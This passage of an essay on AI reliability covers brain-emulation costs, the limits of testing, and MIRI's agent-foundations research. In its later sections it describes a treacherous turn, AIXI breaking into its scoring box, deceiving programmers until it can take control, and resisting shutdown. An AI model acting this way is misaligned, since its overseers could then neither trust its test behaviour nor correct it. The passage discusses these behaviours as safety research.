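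$$\frac{2 \times 10^{15}}{8 \times 10^{10}} = 25{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The estimate rounds this down to 20,000. Nobody has shown that a brain model still behaves properly without its weakest synapses, and the resources needed vary considerably with how many synapses the modellers can drop.

| Weak synapses dropped | Chips | Cost per hour | Cost per hour of thought at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
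| None | 40,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| A moderate share | 20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Most | 10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |

All three rows assume that the program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. This saves an enormous amount of computation because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, but nobody has tried it on a network spread over thousands of chips. A program that had to update every synapse 10,000 times a second would need 400,000 to 1,000,000 chips and cost $800,000 to $2 million an hour.

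The speed limit matters even more for safety. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step, and the neurons' arithmetic takes about 11. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds, which is less than the arithmetic needs. Simpler neurons or more chips would help, but at a hundred times human speed a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to travel between machines and back. Salamon's thousandfold speed-up is therefore out of reach on hardware of this kind. With a speed-up of five, a four-year lead gives the emulations 20 years of thinking time, instead of the 4,000 years that a thousandfold speed-up would give.

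There would also be few brain emulations. One forecast is that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. One percent of those could run 20 emulations, which at five times human speed would do about as much thinking as 100 people. The same chips could run 25,000 to 50,000 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each.

These prices rule out emulations as ordinary workers, but not as a small group of specialists. A hundred researcher-years of 2,000 hours each would cost

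$$100 \times 2{,}000 \times \$8{,}000 = \$1.6 \text{ billion}$$

That is a large sum for a research group but small compared with what companies spend on AI. A government that trusted nobody else might pay it. Jacob Cannell told the 2023 workshop that emulation must cost no more than AGI to be viable. He also discussed paying once for a few expensive emulations to help get an AGI's behaviour right, then leaving the work to the AGI. Researchers could study an emulation to learn about human values, but they can already interview living people and run experiments with them, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from what people write.

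Distillation might lower the price. Developers would train a smaller network to imitate the emulation's recorded behavior. To match the price of a $200 worker, the smaller network would have to fit on 500 chips at five times human speed, or 100 chips at human speed. That means shrinking the emulation 40 to 200 times, which may be possible. In 2020, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities was $10^{15}$ operations a second, hundreds of times less than the detailed model uses. A distilled copy could then cost less than a person, though probably still more than an AI trained for the job.

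A distilled copy of a brain emulation might no longer be an emulation. A network trained only on the emulation's behaviour would be a simulation, without the internal causes of that behaviour that were the reason for trusting the emulation. Training the network on the activity of each brain region, spike by spike, would preserve more of those causes and provide far more training data.

Developers could probably distil the next few seconds of someone's behaviour quite cheaply, but to learn how a person's beliefs change over years, they might have to run the full emulation through years of simulated time. At $40,000 an hour and five times human speed, each year of the copy's life would cost about $70 million. The copy would also have to live through those years just so that developers could record them.

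### Trusting what nobody designed

An unmodified brain emulation has none of the components built for safety and transparency that Soares required. Anyone who calls it safe therefore has to argue that knowing people well can replace knowing how the system works.

People rely on that argument every day when they trust surgeons without inspecting their brains. They do so because of long experience with human beings, and because hospitals and courts limit the harm that one person can do. But this experience comes from people who have bodies, live among others, think at ordinary speed and cannot copy themselves. An emulation would differ from them in some or all of these ways. No mind has lived that way before, and even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy.

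Our experience with ordinary people is therefore the best guide to an emulation that runs at about human speed, is unaltered, and exists in only a few copies. Such an emulation is not a superintelligence. Every change that would make it superintelligent, such as a large speed-up or a redesigned cortex, makes that experience less relevant. Its makers would then need to understand how it works, which would be hard because nobody designed the brain's parts to be understood.

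Salamon's strongest proposed use for emulations avoids this problem because the emulations would be researchers, not the superintelligence itself. They would have time to choose careful theory over brute force, and the AI they eventually built would be the kind Soares had in mind, software whose parts people had designed to be safe.

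## Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Anyone who trusts an emulation relies on long experience with human minds. Developers of new software lack that experience, so they have to rely on tests or on understanding what they built. Soares's requirement that a highly reliable AI contain components built for safety depends on how much testing can show. In MIRI's account of its approach, he called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient". Developers would also need to understand how the system searches for solutions and why it should find only acceptable ones.

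### The oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment that Soares used as his example. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to put on a chip, so Layzell gave a computer search ten transistors and no capacitors. (Soares mistakenly wrote that the search had avoided the board's built-in capacitors, but this doesn't affect his argument.) The computer set the electronic switches that joined the transistors, measured the output, and bred new settings from the ones that scored best.

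Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had apparently become radio receivers. The metal tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the circuits amplified signals from nearby PCs. Layzell had made the scoring rule reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

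Even the true oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. The circuits did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the real circuit.

Soares asks what would have happened if the researchers had tested their search on a simulated board. A simulator contains only the effects that its programmers thought relevant, and they would probably have left out radio reception. The search could never have produced a radio in the simulator, however often they ran it, and the problem would have appeared only on real hardware. Bird and Layzell make the same point about simulation in general. In earlier work, Layzell had found a circuit that used the measuring oscilloscope as part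 of its wiring and failed without it. The circuit worked in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistance, but the simulation only confirmed what Layzell already suspected.

The researchers did find the radios through testing, though, when they noticed the unsteady signal on an oscilloscope. An extra test works well for finding a fault that is always present, but much less well for finding one that appears once in a million uses.

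### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and that developers run $n$ independent tests without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The developers can reject any value of $p$ that would make their record very unlikely. At the usual 95% confidence, the largest value they cannot reject satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

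The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers use the same bound when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact form, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use the approximation to meet regulators' requirements.

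A million clean runs are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of three per million. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests cannot show this.

Testing becomes impractical when a single failure would be a disaster. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need to run it for about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years, without a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

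Butler and Finelli did this calculation at NASA for systems such as aircraft controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one in ten billion hours. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies because the equipment is so expensive.

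Developers usually fix a fault when a test exposes it. Strictly speaking, they then have a new program with no test record. Some engineers try to get around this by fitting a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each repair, then extending it to predict the final version's reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after its programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the equivalent wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

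Faster computers have since made it possible to test much more software in emulators. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit a similar warning they wrote about 20 years earlier and conclude that it still holds. With more tests, the main doubts shift to the software that runs them and to the test oracle, which decides whether each result was correct. For an AI, the oracle might be a person or another AI judging whether a plan was safe. If that judge always overlooks one kind of failure, even a billion passed tests put no limit on how often that failure happens.

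The requirements have also become stricter. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a protection system with at most a one in 10 million chance of failing when called on, which would take 30 million trials without a failure to show. A newer British reactor design required at most a one in a billion chance, which would take 3 billion trials. Littlewood and Strigini reject a single limit for all software, because a protection system with a few lines of code is much easier to check than an air traffic control network.

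Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions whether software must meet such targets at all. Strigini (2025) points out that scheduled flights are remarkably safe, even though nobody could have demonstrated that level of safety by testing beforehand. Software can be more reliable than anyone can prove. Airliners also have pilots and backup systems, and engineers correct faults after an incident. Developers can handle most mistakes by today's AI in the same way, but Soares worries about a failure that nobody would get the chance to correct.

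### Conditions that the tests missed

The $3/n$ bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A systematic difference between the two is called distribution shift, and even a small one can make the bound useless. Let $s$ be the share of uses that happen in conditions the tests did not cover, $p$ the failure rate in familiar conditions, and $q$ the rate in new ones. The overall failure rate is

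$$(1-s)\,p + s\,q$$

After a million clean runs, $p$ is at most about 0.000003. But the tests give no information about $q$, which could be as high as 1. If only one use in a thousand falls outside the tested conditions, the overall failure rate could be 0.001. In the earlier example, that would be 100,000 failures a day, compared with the 300 that the limit on $p$ seemed to allow. More tests of the same kind would lower that limit but leave $q$ unknown.

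Byrnes distinguishes reliability from robustness in a discussion under *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His example is a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but might work 10% of the time, or never, in cold rain. He thinks developers can make language models very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation. But despite years of work, nobody has made one that users cannot trick into breaking its rules. Users who try to do this make distribution shift worse because they deliberately look for conditions the developers did not test.

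A more capable system might behave differently in tests than in real use. One commenter under Soares's post raised the possibility of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it has gained people's trust and found a nearly fail-proof plan. Such an AI would behave well in tests because it was being tested. This argument assumes that the AI has goals worth hiding and can tell when people are testing it.

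Byrnes argues that testing alone would be insufficient even if the AI deceived no one. He expects companies to want AI that can found and run businesses for years without help, inventing things nobody has thought of, in a world that may have changed a great deal. No safe test environment would closely resemble that world, so developers would need to understand the system well enough to predict how it would behave there.

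### How engineers get past the limit

From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Byrnes says he saw this work up close but was not an expert in it. The team could not test the sensor package in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked there the first time.

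Engineers on such projects write down exactly what the device must do and the conditions it must survive. They then build models that predict the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts, including how often each part is likely to break. They test the device under vibration, vacuum, radiation, heat and cold, and compare the measurements with the predictions. A mismatch means that their model is missing something, even if the device passed. When a realistic full-scale test is possible, they don't rely on the device until the results of that test have also matched the predictions.

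Measuring tells engineers much more than counting passes and failures. Suppose, as a made-up example, that they break 300 steel beams and find an average breaking load of 200 tonnes, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 tonnes. The beams must carry 150 tonnes, which is five standard deviations below the average:

$$\frac{200 - 150}{10} = 5$$

If breaking loads follow a bell curve, about one beam in 3.5 million will be too weak. Showing this by loading beams to 150 tonnes and counting failures would require testing about 10 million beams, with none of them breaking.

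Engineers can rely on fewer tests only if the bell curve holds far beyond the range they measured. If one beam in 10,000 has a hidden crack, the estimated failure rate is too low by a factor of several hundred. Engineers know to look for cracks because people have studied how metal fails.

### Two parts that fail together

Engineers also get very low failure rates by duplicating parts. If two parts each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million:

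$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures have a cause that affects both parts, such as a shared power supply or the same mistake in both designs. Those failures alone happen once in 10,000 uses:

$$0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001$$

The pair now fails about a hundred times as often as the engineers expected.

Engineers can make it plausible that hardware parts fail independently by giving each part its own power supply and shielding. For software, some have tried having separate teams write the same program, then running all the versions and taking a vote on their outputs. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs and run once a second for an hour. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together during the hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, it could be as high as about 1%.

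Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers later got similar results.

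Testing also cannot establish that versions of a program fail independently at the level that matters. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the testers might assume independence and conclude that the system was hundreds of times as reliable as it was.

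A commenter under Byrnes's post thought redundancy could help with superintelligent AI. If 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre were aligned, keeping the rest in check would be like building reliable institutions out of unreliable people, which societies have experience doing. This could work against faults that occur in one AI at a time. But copies of one trained network have identical weights, so a fault in the weights affects all of them. Networks from different companies would probably share fewer faults, but Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to assume they share none.

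### A program with a proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, so formal verification removes the need to estimate a failure rate from samples. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a program that divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Two tests can run every line and still miss that the program fails when the larger number is zero.

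In 2009, a team based mostly in Australia verified an operating-system kernel called seL4. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, so a bug there can damage everything else on the computer. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, which is code written directly in the processor's instructions. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: a general specification of what each operation should do, a more detailed specification of how, and the C code itself. The team took the detailed specification from a working prototype. They proved that anything the C code can do corresponds to something the general specification allows, whatever program runs on the kernel, including a malicious one.

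The proof has about 200,000 lines. The research group Trustworthy Systems wrote it by hand, and a computer checked it. The work took about 20 person-years, 9 of them spent on general tools. The team expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years in total, including writing the code.

The project also provides evidence of how much testing misses. While proving that the C code matched the detailed specification, the team found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of them. Many were simple typing or reading mistakes, but often these could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

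Klein and colleagues designed the kernel from scratch so that they could verify it. They limited the proof to a single processor, kept interruptions to a few chosen points, and banned some common features of C. When a proof became difficult, they could ask the designers to rearrange the code, and they considered this essential to finishing on time. Late changes took a lot of work to verify, and one that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year.

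The history of seL4 supports Soares's phrase "built from the ground up" better than the statistics do. The $3/n$ bound implies that developers need some understanding of a system, but not that they need it while designing the system. The seL4 history suggests that proof is much easier when the designers plan for it, although one small kernel is limited evidence about AI.

The proof also rests on assumptions. It covers 7,500 lines of the C code and leaves out the assembly and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It assumes the hardware works correctly. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, the team later extended the proof to the binary code the processor runs, and proved that programs cannot read or change data without permission. The proof about reading does not cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. A proof covers only the effects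 in its model, so it has the same weakness as a simulated circuit board without radio waves. The advantage of a proof is that the team can write down every assumption for others to check.

Trustworthy Systems warns that proofs establish exactly what people have stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They treat a proof as evidence that a program has no faults at all, and this kind of evidence can be combined with tests. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a proof and its assumptions are correct. If they are wrong, suppose the failure rate is three per million, the most that a million clean runs allow. The expected failure rate is then

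$$0.01 \times 0.000003 = 0.00000003$$

or three in 100 million. This fails if the same oversight undermines both the proof and the tests, as radio reception would have done for anyone who trusted one circuit model for both.

### Agents that nobody can specify

A proof needs a specification, and nobody can write a full one for an AI that acts freely in the world. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 and 2022 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields and write such a specification anyway, perhaps hundreds of pages long. Byrnes replies with the example of an AI that makes money as Jeff Bezos did, by founding a company and running it for decades. Bezos started Amazon in 1994, when nobody knew how to run a cloud-computing business because no such business existed. Nobody could have written daily instructions for him, and an AI is valuable in this role because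 it can work out what to do without them.

This is a strong objection to specifying a whole agent, but Byrnes still considers the engineering practices the minimum for getting a new system right the first time. He suggests that the specification might have to describe the AI's motives rather than its actions, and admits that he does not know how to write or test such a specification.

The objection is weaker against Soares, who asked only for "at least some components" built for safety and transparency. The seL4 kernel is such a component, and the team specified it completely without specifying the programs that run on it. Some choices are open even inside the kernel. For example, the most general specification requires only that the kernel choose some program that is ready to run, and the more detailed version sets the order.

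A component like this could limit what an unspecified agent can do, but it would not make the agent's choices good. Some researchers now apply this idea to trained AI models. The kernel can stop a program from reading a file without permission, but it does not control what the program does with a file it is allowed to read. Soares also wanted theory that would help designers understand the agent's reasoning, and MIRI's research programme was mostly about that.

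### Testing early and scaling up

Cannell replied to Soares in 2015 that developers could test for safety long before an AI became superintelligent. They might start with a population of 100 childlike AIs, keep the safest designs, and check that the AIs stayed benevolent as they became faster, smarter and more numerous. Cannell thought AI was like computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations that are too complicated to analyse formally and judge them by experiment. Cannell added that nobody can guarantee that future human generations will be safe either.

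Soares answered that the builders of expert systems, an older kind of AI based on hand-written rules, could have said the same and would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later developed a theory of reasoning with probabilities that replaced many of their improvised rules. Cannell replied that this theory had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, while neural networks were displacing them almost everywhere.

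Developments since then have supported Cannell's view of how people would build capable AI. Soares had wondered whether a future programmer, asked how an AI understood the world, might answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time", which is close to what today's developers could say. But Cannell also expected developers to have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing", which they lack for the largest networks.

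Building capable AI does not settle whether experiments can show that it is safe. Another commenter objected that a safety result from a small system has to remain valid when the system gets more computing power. Cannell partly agreed and proposed developing a "scaling theory" of how safety changes as AIs grow. High-reliability engineers use this kind of model, and developers could test its predictions at every size. Without a theory, nobody could check the extended trend in the range that matters, which is also the problem with Butler and Finelli's curves for bugs.

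Byrnes compares gradual scaling to testing larger and larger nuclear bombs when a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere. Tests at a tenth and then two-tenths of full power do not make the full-sized bomb safe. The comparison assumes that the danger appears suddenly and that nobody can recover from it. If dangerous behaviour appeared first in mild forms, developers could learn a great deal by scaling up slowly. Nobody knows whether warning signs would always come first, and in a treacherous turn they would not.

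AI developers can accumulate operating hours faster than NASA because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies running for three months would accumulate about 2.2 billion hours. If none of them failed, the developers could claim fewer than about 1.4 failures per billion hours. But most of those hours would be real use, so the developers would learn of a disaster only after it had happened. The claim would also apply only to that model under those conditions, so they would have to start counting again with the next model.

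### Forbidding bad outcomes

Perhaps developers need to specify only what an AI must never do. One commenter under Byrnes's post recommends the methods of Nancy Leveson, who studies industrial accidents. In her approach, engineers list the outcomes they want to avoid, then the states in which something outside their control could cause those outcomes. For example, if lightning must not hit a device, they design the device so that it is never outside during a thunderstorm.

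Byrnes considers the rule "don't break the law". If developers make an AI obey the letter of a list of prohibitions, a clever AI that is trying to get things done will find loopholes, however long the list. If they can make it obey the spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would be enough. Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably does either.

His argument works best against prohibitions that depend on judgement, such as those on causing harm or deceiving someone. It is less convincing where designers can state the forbidden event precisely and one component controls every way of causing it. For example, the seL4 kernel can enforce a rule against changing protected memory because programs can only change memory through the kernel. Designers could list many such rules and verify the component that enforces each one. Harm could still occur by a route that nobody listed, such as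 a circuit board's tracks picking up radio signals.

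## Designing an agent from first principles: the MIRI programme

For most of the 2010s, MIRI worked on theory it thought people would need before they could design a reliable AI. Soares chose problems by asking which ones would remain unsolved even if the task were made far easier, with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. If nobody can write the program even then, an idea is missing, and faster computers won't help.

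Soares used chess as his model for this kind of work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by listing every possible move and reply to the end of the game, then working backwards to find the best move. No computer can finish that list, and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in the 1990s, did not try to. But its programmers still needed the idea of a tree of moves that a program can search backwards. In MIRI's account of its approach, Soares wrote that its researchers tended to think similarly large parts of AI theory were still missing.

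His other examples, such as Turing's theory of computation and Kolmogorov's theory of probability, are also successes, so they show that theory can come decades before practice, but not how often it does. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that practice has often come first, but argued that theory must come first when a mistake could cost lives.

### AIXI and the box that keeps score

Researchers already knew how to solve some problems with unlimited computing power. For example, Soares imagines an indestructible box that shows a program pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The program could treat every possible computer program as a guess about what is inside the box. It would discard the guesses that disagree with what the box has done so far, favour the simpler ones among the rest, and give whichever answers they predict will score highest.

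In 2000 Marcus Hutter described this method as an idealised agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and named it AIXI. If there are $m$ steps in total, AIXI's action at step $k$ is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big(r_k+\dots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for the agent's actions, observations and rewards, or scores. The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a general-purpose computer, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The last sum adds the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all the programs that would produce a given history of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. If only those two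 fitted the history so far, AIXI would give the shorter one a probability of 8/9.

The term in brackets is the total reward from now until the last step. The alternating "max" and sum symbols work backwards, much as Shannon's method does. At every future step, AIXI picks the action with the highest total reward, averaged over what the box might do next. Nobody can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to check and no general way to tell which ones will ever produce an answer. It is useful as an exact definition of the ideal solution.

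The box has to be indestructible because AIXI adds up nothing except rewards. Suppose, as a made-up example, that honest answers earn 0.9 points a step for 1,000 steps. Breaking into the box takes 10 steps that earn nothing, and afterwards the box pays the maximum of 1 point every time. The two plans earn

$$1{,}000 \times 0.9 = 900 \quad \text{and} \quad 990 \times 1 = 990$$

so AIXI breaks into the box. The formula has worked exactly as written. The programmers wanted good answers, but they gave it only scores to maximise.

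Punishing the agent for trying to seize the reward signal would not solve this. Soares and Fallenstein expected such an agent to deceive and placate its programmers until it was strong enough to take control anyway. They concluded that researchers need a way to score an agent on what happens in the world, not only on what it observes.

### Finding the diamond

In the diamond example, programmers have a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and some robotic factories and laboratories. They want it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, defined as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they do not care what it takes apart to get the carbon. There is no longer a box that gives out scores, so the program has to work out for itself how much diamond there is.

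Soares's sketch of such a program has three parts. The program models the world from its observations, predicts what would happen under each plan, and ranks the predicted futures. In symbols, it looks for the plan

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid \text{observations}) \; D\big(F(w,a)\big)$$

Here $w$ is a model of the world, and $P$ is the probability of that model given the observations. $F(w,a)$ is the future that the model predicts if the computer carries out plan $a$, and $D$ gives the amount of diamond in that future.

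$D$ has nothing to count in AIXI's models, which are programs that reproduce the agent's sensor readings. One of those programs may keep track of every carbon atom in its memory, but AIXI uses only the program's output. The programmers could have $D$ evaluate predicted camera images, but then holding a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera would work as well as making them. So $D$ needs a model in which it can identify carbon atoms and bonds. In 2015 Soares wrote that researchers did not have a clear picture of how to build one, even by brute force.

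Even if the programmers wrote a working $D$, it might fail when the computer learned more physics. Suppose the computer's first model is a list of atoms, each with its element and bonds, and $D$ counts the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The computer then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and replaces its list. No entry in the new list is labelled "carbon", so $D$ returns zero for every future and the computer ranks every plan the same. The programmers could rewrite $D$ to count clusters with six protons, but this version could fail too when the computer discovers quantum mechanics, in which particles are disturbances in fields. To keep $D$ working, they would have to write each new version before anyone knew the physics it was for.

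People manage this without difficulty. They start at a middle level of description, with things like rocks and other people, and add lower levels as they learn about atoms and fields. Someone who studies quantum mechanics can still recognise rocks. Soares and Fallenstein called the general problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of kinds of things a model contains.

The diamond example is hard to dismiss when applied to programs that people write by hand. Diamond has a much clearer definition than compassion, so anyone who can't specify diamond is even further from specifying what people value. The example's implications for systems that learn are less clear. Soares and Fallenstein noted that nobody can write a rule for recognising cats, but a program can learn one from examples. A program might learn to recognise diamond in the same way, though it is unclear whether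 the concept would stay accurate once the program's understanding of the world changed.

### Agents inside the world they model

Soares and Fallenstein's technical agenda covered six topics. They grouped four of them as "highly reliable agent design", research on the basic principles of reasoning and decision-making that a trustworthy AI would need. The four were world models, decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and trust in smarter successors. The other two topics were tolerance of programmers' errors and learning what people value.

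Besides ontology identification, the work on world models had to account for a real agent being part of its world. In AIXI's formula, the agent and its environment exchange only actions, observations and rewards, but a real computer runs on the world's physics and can be damaged by it. Its designers would therefore need to say which possible worlds contain the computer, which of those are simplest, and how to score its performance in them. Soares and Fallenstein listed these as open questions.

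Predicting the effects of a plan raises a problem for decision theory, the study of what makes a decision good. To choose the best action, a program has to compare it with actions it will not take. But a deterministic program does only one thing in a given situation, and a perfect model of a world containing the program already determines which. Nobody had a satisfactory account of how to construct the imaginary world in which the program does something else.

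The difficulty is clearest when a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The copies cannot affect each other, so a program using standard causal reasoning treats the other player's choice as fixed. Defecting then earns one more point whatever the other player does, so both copies defect and get 1 point each. But identical programs always make the same choice, so they either both get 2 points or both get 1, and cooperating is better.

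Now suppose that the other program is not an exact copy but makes the same choice 98% of the time. If the agent may count on that match, its expected points are

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.98 \times 2 + 0.02 \times 0 = 1.96 \qquad \text{defect: } 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 3 = 1.04$$

The arithmetic assumes that the other program's choice correlates with the agent's own even though neither causes the other. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of when this assumption is justified, for example when the other program is the same algorithm written in another programming language. They thought the question mattered because advanced AI systems would often deal with others that could predict them. They pointed to some progress in 2014, when Mihály Bárász and colleagues designed programs that read each other's source code and use mathematical proofs to decide whether to cooperate. Some of these programs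 cooperate in a single round of the game, and no opponent can exploit them.

### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a box containing a complicated machine of ramps and levers, which drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can reasonably give each chute a probability. Someone who knows exactly how the machine is built may still be unable to work out where the ball will land, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that person to be uncertain, because the machine's design determines the answer. Any real computer is in the second person's position when it reasons about the effects of a complicated plan.

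The agenda asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. A limited reasoner cannot make all its probabilities consistent, because that would require it to know all of logic. In 2013 Hutter and colleagues defined a set of probabilities with desirable properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program could even approximate it.

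In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Soares and Benson-Tilsen, made the best-known advance on this problem. They imagined a market in which traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays 1 dollar if its statement turns out to be true, so its price on day $n$, $P_n(\varphi)$, acts as the probability of the statement $\varphi$. A theorem-proving program gradually settles more statements. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. The group called the prices a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can exploit them, and proved that a computer program can produce such prices.

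Many desirable properties follow from this one condition. Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for shares in statements like "this digit of π is a 7", about digits too far along for it to have calculated yet. If nobody has a quick way to predict the digits, about a tenth of them will turn out to be 7s. A trader could sell one share for each digit and gain on average

$$\$0.20 - \$0.10 = \$0.10$$

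per digit, forever. Since no such trader can exist, the price has to approach 10 cents. By similar arguments, the prices of a statement and its opposite eventually add up to 1 dollar.

The theorem guarantees nothing about how good the prices are on any particular day, only in the long run, and the program that produces them is far too slow to use. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the result "an interesting hint" about how probability works in mathematics, but not a full answer. That seems fair. The result was an answer to a question researchers had worked on since at least the 1950s, but it did not bring anyone noticeably closer to building a safe machine.

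### Trusting a smarter successor

People might build a superintelligence indirectly, by first building an AI that improves itself or designs a more capable successor. The outcome would then depend on how well the first AI judges the next. The first AI cannot check what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. Soares and Fallenstein named this problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

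They studied it in formal logic, where an AI acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. Suppose that the AI and its successor use the same logical system, $T$. To approve the successor, the AI has to trust the successor's proofs. For any claim $\varphi$, such as "this action is safe", it needs to know that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Logicians write this as $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. But Löb's theorem, from the 1950s, rules this out for any claim that $T$ does not already prove:

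$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

A system that trusted all its own proofs would prove every claim, including false ones such as "every action is safe". An AI can consistently trust a successor that uses a weaker logical system, but then an AI trying to improve itself would have to weaken its logic with each generation.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that this problem might look like a quirk of formal logic, since a practical AI would mostly reason with probabilities, but said that many of the same obstacles had appeared in early probabilistic versions. Some partial solutions existed in 2014, and in 2018 Soares reported finding a solution to the original version while working on something else.

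### Off switches and human values

The agenda also covered AI that people can correct. Like Soares's imagined machine for curing cancer, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal. Penalties for deception do not remove that reason, and a clever agent might find a way to deceive people that falls outside the programmers' definition of deception. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents with no incentive to deceive.

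They worked on a small version called the shutdown problem. The programmers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but that does not try to press the button itself or stop anyone from pressing it. Stuart Armstrong proposed a technique called utility indifference. Let $U_N$ be the value that the agent gives to its normal work and $U_S$ the value that it gives to shutting down. When someone presses the button, the agent pursues $U_S$ plus a bonus

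$$c = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

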